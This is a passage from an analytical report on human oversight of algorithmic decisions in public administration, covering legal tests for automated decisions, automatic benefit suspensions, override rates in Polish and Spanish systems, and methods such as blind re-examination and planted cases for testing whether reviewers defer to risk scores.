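Under an April 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget, a US federal agency's AI system is "high-impact" if its output serves as a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights or access to government services. The agency must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who oversee it and offer a way to appeal.

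The memorandum's test differs from Article 22 in two useful ways. A system can be high-impact even if a person oversees and signs each decision. The test also covers "actions", so an agency cannot avoid it by calling a suspension a temporary administrative step. But the memorandum is an instruction to federal agencies, so it does not bind a state government that runs its own benefits program.

| Test | Payments continue during the inquiry | Payments stop at once |
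|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22: "solely" automated | The inquiry probably falls outside; the finding falls inside if the investigator's part is a token gesture | An automated decision, lawful only under an exception |
| SCHUFA ruling: "draws strongly" | The score may be the decision if investigators rely heavily on it | The program has already acted, so the ruling adds little |
| UK Act: "no meaningful human involvement" | Depends on what the investigator does before the finding | Solely automated, so safeguards apply |
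| AI Act, Article 6(3): "preparatory task" | No exemption, because the program profiles people; the office may dispute that it evaluates eligibility | No exemption, and high-risk status is hard to dispute |
| US policy: "principal basis" | Probably not high-impact if the finding rests on the investigator's own evidence | High-impact if the benefit is federal |

### What happens before anyone looks

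Suppose each office flags 1,000 claims a year, 300 of them fraudulent. Each claim pays €200 a week, and investigators take eight weeks to reach a file. The office that suspends payments withholds €1,600 from each of the 700 people who did nothing wrong, or €1.12 million. It also avoids paying €480,000 to the 300 fraudulent claimants, while the office that keeps paying may never recover some of that money.

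Better investigators cannot reduce the €1.12 million withheld, because even if they correctly dismiss all 700 cases, those claimants have already gone eight weeks without money. The office can repay them but cannot reverse an eviction. If the queue grows to 16 weeks, the amount withheld doubles.

A wrong finding at the end can do as much harm. At the error rates in the earlier tax example, careful investigators would wrongly confirm 35 of the 700 cases, and investigators swayed by the tip would wrongly confirm 140. If each wrong finding costs a claimant a year's benefit, claimants would lose €364,000 to the careful group's errors and about €1.46 million to the swayed group's. The harm therefore depends heavily on whether investigators gather and weigh evidence, but nobody can tell from the signature whether they did, because both groups sign the same form.

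A suspension also changes what happens if an investigator does nothing. While payments continue, the investigator has to establish fraud to stop them. After a suspension, they stay stopped until someone acts, and a busy investigator may leave an unclear file alone. The claimant then has to prove her honesty, possibly without money for the phone calls and documents she needs.

Some automatic measures are still reasonable. A bank that briefly holds a flagged Pix transfer does little harm to an honest customer, and without the hold the money might be lost for good. The benefits office could set a similar time limit and restart payments if nobody has examined the file within a week. People who did nothing wrong would then have a total of €140,000 withheld instead of €1.12 million.

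Duration matters in the legal tests only through words such as "significant", so it is unclear whether a one-week suspension would count as a significant effect. It might not for a claimant with savings, but it might cause a claimant without savings to miss her rent.

### Several stages and one signature

Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, analyse how Article 22 applies to processes with several stages, some automated and some manual. They identify five difficulties, all of which can arise in a benefits office.

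Human involvement may be adequate for most people but absent for some. An office might have investigators examine 950 of its 1,000 flagged claims, while the program automatically suspends the 50 with the highest scores. Investigators would then handle 95% of the flagged claims, but that would not protect the other 50 claimants.

It may also be unclear which step counts as the decision. The office could point to the score, the suspension, the investigator's finding or the letter that ends the benefit. An office that wants to avoid Article 22 will choose the finding, because a person made it. The later SCHUFA ruling partly resolves this, because it allows the score to count as the decision when others rely on it strongly.

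Another difficulty is whether Article 22 requires an effect to have happened. A program that scores every claimant could stop anyone's payments, but it stops only a few people's. Article 22 protects everyone the program scores if potential effects count, but only those who lose money if the effect must be actual. In the second case, the office cannot know in advance who those people will be.

An automated stage can also rule out an outcome before a person becomes involved. Suppose a program rejects half the applications for an emergency grant, and a panel considers the rest. However carefully the panel reads its files, it cannot award a grant to someone whose application it never receives. Not opening a fraud inquiry can be just as final, though this usually benefits the claimant.

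Finally, Binns and Veale warn that focusing on the last step can distract from the earlier ones. By the time an investigator opens a file, developers have chosen which records to use and managers have set the threshold. Hildebrandt's review suggests that this point may be the most important of the five, because the earlier steps shape the choices open to the person who decides.

Binns and Veale doubt that courts or regulators can interpret Article 22 clearly, fairly and consistently in many realistic cases. Their doubts are persuasive, because an office can change the order of its steps more quickly than a court can interpret them. But a claimant has some protection even where Article 22 does not apply. Hildebrandt, drawing on their analysis, notes that an office that processes personal data still needs a legal basis, must be transparent and must follow the GDPR's general principles.

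### Do oversight rules make flawed systems easier to adopt?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty of them, all passed or proposed legislation, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Others emphasise human discretion or require meaningful human input. Washington State, for example, allows government agencies to use face recognition for high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review".

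Green argues that all three approaches require people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, and that most of the research suggests they cannot do so reliably. The rules can then make things worse by letting an agency buy a program that would be unacceptable on its own, because the law treats the human reviewer as a safeguard. When the program harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved its output.

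Child protection work offers one answer to Green's objection. Staff in Colorado and Allegheny County used risk scores well without deferring to them, and both groups had heard a new account of the family that the model had not used. Green defines oversight as human judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a prediction, and his objection is strongest when the reviewer has only the algorithm's output and the data behind it.

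Another answer is that an imperfect reviewer may still be better than none. If she corrects even a tenth of the program's false tips, some people avoid a wrongful penalty. Green does not propose removing reviewers, but his argument implies that the promise of review could persuade an agency to adopt a bad program it would otherwise have rejected. The reviewer might then correct a tenth of the program's errors, when rejecting the program would have prevented them all.

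Green therefore proposes a two-stage process he calls institutional oversight. An agency must first justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, with evidence that any human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public must then review and approve the justification before the agency may use the algorithm. The agency must not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, even with a human reviewer.

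The proposal would have stopped the benefits office from relying on a signature. But the office can hardly show that its investigators correct the program's mistakes until they have used it. One solution is to approve a limited pilot first, in which no tip can stop anyone's payments. Amsterdam's pilot of Smart Check produced this kind of evidence.

*Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a report to the Administrative Conference of the United States, similarly calls a "human in the loop" an unsatisfactory safeguard because the review is not always meaningful. It also points out that policies use words such as "fair", "safe" and "explainable" without defining how to measure them. The report advises on procedure and does not represent the conference's own position.

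Karanicolas's report distinguishes harm to a whole system from harm to individuals, which makes it particularly relevant to automatic suspensions. Many AI policies depend on risk assessments, which deal better with structural harms and with those that agencies can predict and count. A program that wrongly suspends 700 claimants may look acceptable in an assessment that covers millions of payments. Karanicolas recommends that agencies consider worst cases, publish their assessments and plan how to retire a system that fails. He accepts that enforcement agencies may need to keep some details secret, but only where disclosure would clearly harm enforcement and that harm outweighs the public interest.

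### What oversight requires, and who answers for the result

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls oversight "meaningful" if a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" if it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. To establish that oversight works by that standard, an office has to know whether decisions became better, not just show that somebody was present.

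Much of the paper concerns assumptions that make oversight look stronger than it is, such as the assumption that a program will hand unusual cases to a person. The program may be unable to recognise them, so the EDPS recommends that designers build in rules for doing so. For instance, a benefits program could refer a claim when official income records conflict with what the claimant declared. Programs should also report their confidence and give reasons that the reviewer can assess.

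The EDPS argues that a process with a human supervisor is still in effect automated if the reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, organisations should therefore presume "automation by default" and apply effective oversight. This goes further than the wording of Article 22, although the EDPS says that the paper offers no legal interpretation. Under this approach, the office that keeps paying would treat the finding as automated unless it has evidence that its investigators reach their own conclusions.

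Reviewers also need real authority. An employee may fear blame for rejecting a recommendation, as the English police officers did, or feel unqualified to question it. External advisers can lack authority too. In 2020 Ofqual, an exams regulator in the UK, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Its external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

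This affects who should take the blame. Under the GDPR, the organisation that decides how and why to use personal data is responsible for complying with the rules, and it cannot pass that duty to an employee by having her sign a form. The EDPS likewise warns against adding a person to deflect accountability. It is fair to hold an investigator responsible for ignoring a bank statement she had time to read, but her managers should be held responsible if they gave her six minutes per file, denied her access to the records or penalised her for dismissing cases.

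The same reasoning applies to an automatic suspension. No investigator takes part in it, so the manager who authorised the program to stop payments should sign the suspension rule and explain why the risk of fraud justifies it. The investigator who opens the file eight weeks later is responsible for deciding promptly whether to restore the payments, but not for the weeks the claimant has already gone without them.

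## How can an organisation test whether its tips are still only advice?

A benefits office that says its fraud program's tips are only advice can break that claim into six conditions and search its records for signs that any of them has failed.

| Condition | Observation that would show it failing |
|---|---|
| The investigator has authority to disagree | She needs a supervisor's approval to dismiss a tip but not to confirm it |
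| She has enough time | She closes files before the documents she asked for could have arrived |
| She has evidence that does not come from the machine | Her findings cite only the score and the records behind it |
| She faces no penalty for dismissing a tip | Managers discipline staff for wrong dismissals but not for wrong confirmations, or set targets for confirmed cases |
| The tip triggers nothing by itself | A payment stops before any person has acted |
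| Somebody examines some unflagged cases | Every case that the office opened last year had a flag |

A single file can show that the fifth condition is not met. For the other conditions, it usually takes a pattern across several files, because an experienced investigator may rightly close an obvious case within minutes.

An organisation that checks only whether staff have the authority to override a program can easily overlook penalties for using it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared the income that welfare claimants had reported with tax records and issued debt notices where the two differed. Employees were supposed to review the notices and could reject them, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

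*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), suggests asking whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm and, if not, whether they can get it. A program may flag a large sum caused by a misplaced comma, or an address that the person left blank because it is protected. A telephone call could clear up either case. The draft also warns that further questions can burden the person, so more evidence is not always better.

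The AP adds that people find their own judgement harder to explain, and so harder to defend, than a precise score. An office that requires written reasons for dismissing a tip but not for confirming one adds to that disadvantage, and could instead require reasons for both.

### Approving a result or helping to reach it

An investigator's authority also depends on what the software lets her do. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use the theory of computation to distinguish people who can only approve or stop a machine's work from those who take part in it. They model the process as a machine that sometimes pauses to consult a person. A consultation is a *real query* only if the person's different answers can lead to different sets of possible results, and the power to stop the machine does not make it one.

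| Set-up | Real queries | Route planner | Benefits program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | The driver accepts or rejects one route | The investigator approves or cancels a penalty that the program has drafted |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | The driver chooses from several routes | The investigator reads the file and chooses the finding |
| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly without limit | The driver helps from the start, including with where and when to travel | The investigator corrects an income figure, has the claim scored again and asks for more records before deciding |

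The office can look for real queries by rerunning copies of old cases through the software with the investigator's answers changed. If even one result changes, her answer can matter. It is harder to show that she is truly involved, because a series of questions may be equivalent to something simpler. Twenty yes-or-no questions, for example, may amount to one choice at the end from a list of 1,048,576 options, although no person could read such a list. Chiodo and colleagues say that ruling out a simpler equivalent requires a deep analysis of the whole process.

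They prefer involved interaction because each question gives the person some insight into what the machine is doing, but this makes it harder to establish whose input caused a mistake. They also warn that many small exchanges can hide superficial engagement.

For a tipping system, this classification is a better test of the investigator's authority than of the evidence she gathers. An investigator who visits a claimant, examines her bank statements and then enters one finding performs only an endpoint action. Another who answers twenty questions about the program's own data is more involved but may learn nothing new. The set-up can also change in use. Chiodo and colleagues describe SCHUFA's credit scoring as an endpoint action that worked like trivial monitoring, because the lender's staff could choose but nearly always followed the score.

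### Two offices that each dismiss 700 cases

The dismissal rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it is little help in judging how investigators decide. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 flagged cases, of which 240 are real, and each dismisses 700 and confirms 300. They have the same dismissal rate, even though staff at the first office dismiss cases at random and those at the second weigh the evidence.

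| | Random office | Careful office |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases confirmed | 72 | 228 |
| Unfounded cases confirmed | 228 | 72 |
| Real cases dismissed | 168 | 12 |
| Unfounded cases dismissed | 532 | 688 |

A 70% rejection rate is not strong evidence that staff judge the machine's tips independently. Both offices can report that rate, but only 24% of the random office's findings are right, compared with 76% of the careful office's. Neither office can tell from its own records what share of its findings are right, because they contain only what the investigators concluded.

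Appeals would expose some of the random office's 228 wrong findings, but only when the person affected knows how to appeal and can afford to. Nobody would appeal against the dismissal of a real case.

A target for dismissals would make matters worse. If managers required investigators to reject at least 70% of tips, a busy investigator could comply by closing files at random. A sudden change in the dismissal rate is still useful. If the rate falls from 70% to 40% while the program and the claimants stay the same, managers have good reason to look at the files.

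### Low override rates in Poland and Spain

Two European systems are well known because staff rarely overruled them. Both advise on every case instead of selecting some for investigation, so their override rates are not directly comparable with a tipping system's dismissal rates. They still show that a low override rate can have many explanations.

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that scored 24 pieces of information about each unemployed person and assigned one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could apply for. Clerks could change the profile, but according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics showed that they did so in just under 1% of cases. Later research put the figure below 4%.

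The rate alone could mean that the program was excellent, but other evidence makes that unlikely. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks mostly lacked time to consider the result and feared trouble with supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Clerks had to justify their choice only when it differed from the program's. The conditions on authority, time and penalties were therefore all unmet in at least some offices.

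Even so, the program did not necessarily decide the other 96% to 99% of cases. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that staff who were critical of the algorithm hesitated to correct it openly, but sometimes worked around it without leaving a visible override. Clerks entered most of the answers themselves, so they could choose answers that produced the profile they wanted, and the record would then show that they had agreed with the computer.

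Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed* describes three ways clerks used the profiling tool. Many treated its result as final, others made it part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted the profile to match what the unemployed person expected. A single override rate does not distinguish between these uses.

The Polish profiles also had no correct answer to check them against. An independent caseworker could have judged what help a person needed, but not which profile was right, because the ministry had set the formula so that about 60% of people would fall into the middle profile and 20% into each of the others. It later changed the proportions to 70% and 15%, and estimated that this would affect the classification of more than a tenth of the unemployed. That is probably more people than the clerks' open corrections affected.

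Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk of further violence against women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the program proposes a risk level that guides the protection the woman receives. Officers could raise the proposed level but not lower it, and Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that they kept it in about 95% of cases.

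This suggests that the program had great influence over protection, which would be alarming if officers accepted low scores despite signs of danger. But the officers supplied the answers, so the score already reflected some of their judgement. The 5% also leaves out cases in which officers thought the level was too high, because they could not lower it. And if the program underestimated the danger in 5% of cases, officers might have corrected those cases or different ones. To find out, somebody would have to compare individual decisions with independent assessments and with what later happened to the women.

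### Examining the case again without the score

Blind re-examination can distinguish between the two offices that each dismissed 700 cases. A second investigator re-examines a sample of the same cases without knowing what the program or the first investigator concluded.

1. The office draws 50 confirmed and 50 dismissed cases by lot, so that it can measure both kinds of mistake.
2. A clerk removes the score, the first finding and any notes that reveal them.
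3. The clerk mixes in some unflagged files from the random slice.
4. An investigator who has never worked on these cases gathers her own evidence and records a finding.
5. A third person settles disagreements without knowing which finding came first.
6. The office calculates how many confirmations and how many dismissals were wrong.

If the re-examination is accurate, about 12 of the random office's 50 confirmations will be correct, compared with 38 of the careful office's. The margin of error is around six cases, so the difference is very unlikely to be obscured by chance. Among the 50 dismissed cases, the second investigator should find about 12 real ones in the random office and one in the careful office.

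Second investigators make mistakes too. If they had the same error rates as the careful tax auditors in the earlier example, they would flag about three of the careful office's 50 dismissals as real cases, but on average fewer than one of those three would be real. The third person's work in step 5 therefore matters most where real cases are rare.

The test takes a lot of work. Investigating 100 of 1,000 cases again adds about a tenth to the work of the original investigations. In a less demanding version, the second investigator reads only the evidence already in the file. This can show whether the finding follows from that evidence, but not what the first investigator failed to look for. If the score led the first investigator to collect only incriminating documents, the second may read the same documents and agree with her.

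A second inquiry also burdens people the office has already cleared. The office should check bank records or other documents first and contact the person only if those don't settle the question. Before starting, it should decide how to repay anyone it finds was wrongly penalised, and whether to reopen cases it finds were wrongly dismissed.

Some evidence disappears quickly, so a social worker who visits a family three months later may see a very different home. A child protection agency could instead send two workers on the same visit, only one of whom has seen the score, and have each write down a conclusion before they discuss the case.

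### Withholding the score from some investigators

Re-examination measures how often investigators are right, but they may be wrong for reasons unrelated to the program. To measure the score's influence, the office has to compare decisions made with and without it.

1. The office chooses its measure in advance, for example the share of unfounded cases that investigators confirm.
2. It decides by lot where investigators will see the score.
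3. It gives everyone the same access to other evidence and the same amount of time.
4. It has a sample from both groups re-examined blind, because it otherwise won't know which confirmed cases were unfounded.

If the score raises wrong confirmations from 5% to 20%, a test with about 75 unfounded cases in each group has roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes that the cases are independent. If the office draws lots case by case, each investigator handles some files with a score and some without, and her experience of one group may change how she treats the other.

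*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) examines this problem using a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A single judge saw a risk score for defendants in even-numbered cases but not in odd-numbered ones. The usual analysis assumes that a score in one case does not affect the decision in another. But judges like to be consistent, so one who sees scores in only half her cases may ignore them, or apply the patterns she has learned from them to cases without scores.

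In their first model, a judge is more likely to follow the program if she sees its scores often. When the recommendation differs from her own view, she follows it with probability

J = b + a × (share of her cases so far that had a score)

Here b is her basic willingness to follow the program, a is how much that willingness grows with exposure, and ρ is the average change in decisions if she always followed the recommendation. A test that shows scores in half of each judge's cases measures an effect of ρ(b + a/2). If she saw a score in every case, the effect would be ρ(b + a). The test therefore underestimates the effect of full use by aρ/2. With b at 0.3, a at 0.4 and ρ at 20 percentage points, the test measures an effect of 10 points, while full use would produce 14.

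The second model has the opposite result. The judge has limited capacity to act on high-risk scores, so she follows fewer recommendations as she sees more of them:

J = b − a × (share of her cases so far with a visible high-risk score)

If b is 0.7, a is 0.4, ρ is 20 points and half of all cases get high-risk scores, the same test gives 12 points, while full use would produce 10. Raji and Liu acknowledge that the evidence for this behaviour is mixed, since other research has found that people under pressure rely on algorithms more. In a third model, the judge learns when the program was wrong and trusts it less after seeing many errors.

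The researchers who ran the Dane County trial tested for influence between cases and found no statistically significant effect. Their test depended on the order of the cases, but Raji and Liu point out that changing the order leaves the judge's overall exposure at one half, so such a test cannot detect a response to that exposure.

An office can draw lots by investigator rather than by case, so that some investigators see the score in all their cases and others in none. This is much closer to how the office would work with or without the program. The office can also show investigators the score in different shares of their cases, such as 10%, 50% and 90%, to learn whether seeing it more often changes how they respond.

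This design needs many more investigators. Suppose ten investigators handle 100 cases each, and 5% of the variation in findings comes from differences between investigators. Their 1,000 cases then provide only about as much information as 170 independent ones. An office with five investigators would have to join with other offices, or accept a case-by-case test and treat its result as a rough guide.

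Raji and Liu also simulated several judges using the Dane County data. Changing how the scores were distributed altered the estimated effect up to tenfold for non-white women but barely changed it for white men. The simulated judges behaved as the models prescribed, so these results show how badly a test could mislead, but not how often real tests do. The argument still affects how to read the Colorado child protection trial, which randomised by household while the same staff discussed families with and without scores. If seeing some scores reminded staff to consider every family's history, the trial underestimated the tool's benefit.

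Withholding a score is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether seeing it helps. Where a missed warning could lead to a death, a supervisor could see all the scores and step in when one is extremely high. This protects people but makes the two groups more alike, so the test needs more cases. The office should also decide in advance what result would end the trial early.

### Planting cases with known answers

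Airports test baggage screeners with software that inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag. The software records whether the screener notices the weapon and, when she reacts, displays a message that it was artificial. Her supervisors know the right answer for every planted image, but rarely for ordinary bags.

To test whether investigators defer to a program, an office needs a different kind of planted case, one that is unfounded but has a high score. The evidence that clears the person should be outside the program's records, such as a letter showing that the money in the account was an inheritance. An investigator who confirms the case has not looked far enough. If other investigators receive the same file with a low score or none, the difference in how often the groups confirm it shows how much the score influenced them.

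Researchers have used this approach with medical staff. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong. In another study, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients, and chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

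Similar evidence about investigators is scarce. Akue (2026), in *AI-assisted risk assessment in investigative contexts*, plans to show the same invented terrorism case to at least 120 people with police or intelligence experience. Every suspicious sign in the case has a possible innocent explanation. One group will see no score, and four groups will see different versions of one. With about 24 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of around 40 percentage points or more between two groups. It also takes participants about ten minutes, so it cannot show what they would do with a week to make inquiries.

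Planted cases take far more work in an investigating office than at an airport. An airport screener spends seconds on an image, but a false benefits file needs consistent bank records and perhaps somebody to answer the telephone, and it takes as long to investigate as a real one. The results also give only a very rough estimate of an individual investigator's error rate. If an investigator wrongly confirms two of ten planted cases, her true rate could be from about 3% to 56%. If the whole office wrongly confirmed 20% of 200 planted cases, the margin of error would be about six points, or somewhat more if investigators differ widely.

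Too many planted false tips would also change the behaviour the office wants to measure. In Raji and Liu's third model, investigators who keep finding errors learn to distrust the program, so they might start to dismiss good tips. In baggage screening, by contrast, real weapons are so rare that screeners may stop expecting them. Frequent artificial weapons help keep screeners alert.

No planted case should lead to action against a real person, so the office has to use invented identities and stop any letter or payment order before it goes out. A false report of child abuse could delay a visit to a child in danger, so agencies that handle such reports should use planted cases only in training sessions. Staff should know that the office uses planted cases, but not which cases they are. Managers should not punish individuals for the results, because an investigator who fears being caught by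 a planted false tip has a reason to dismiss real cases.
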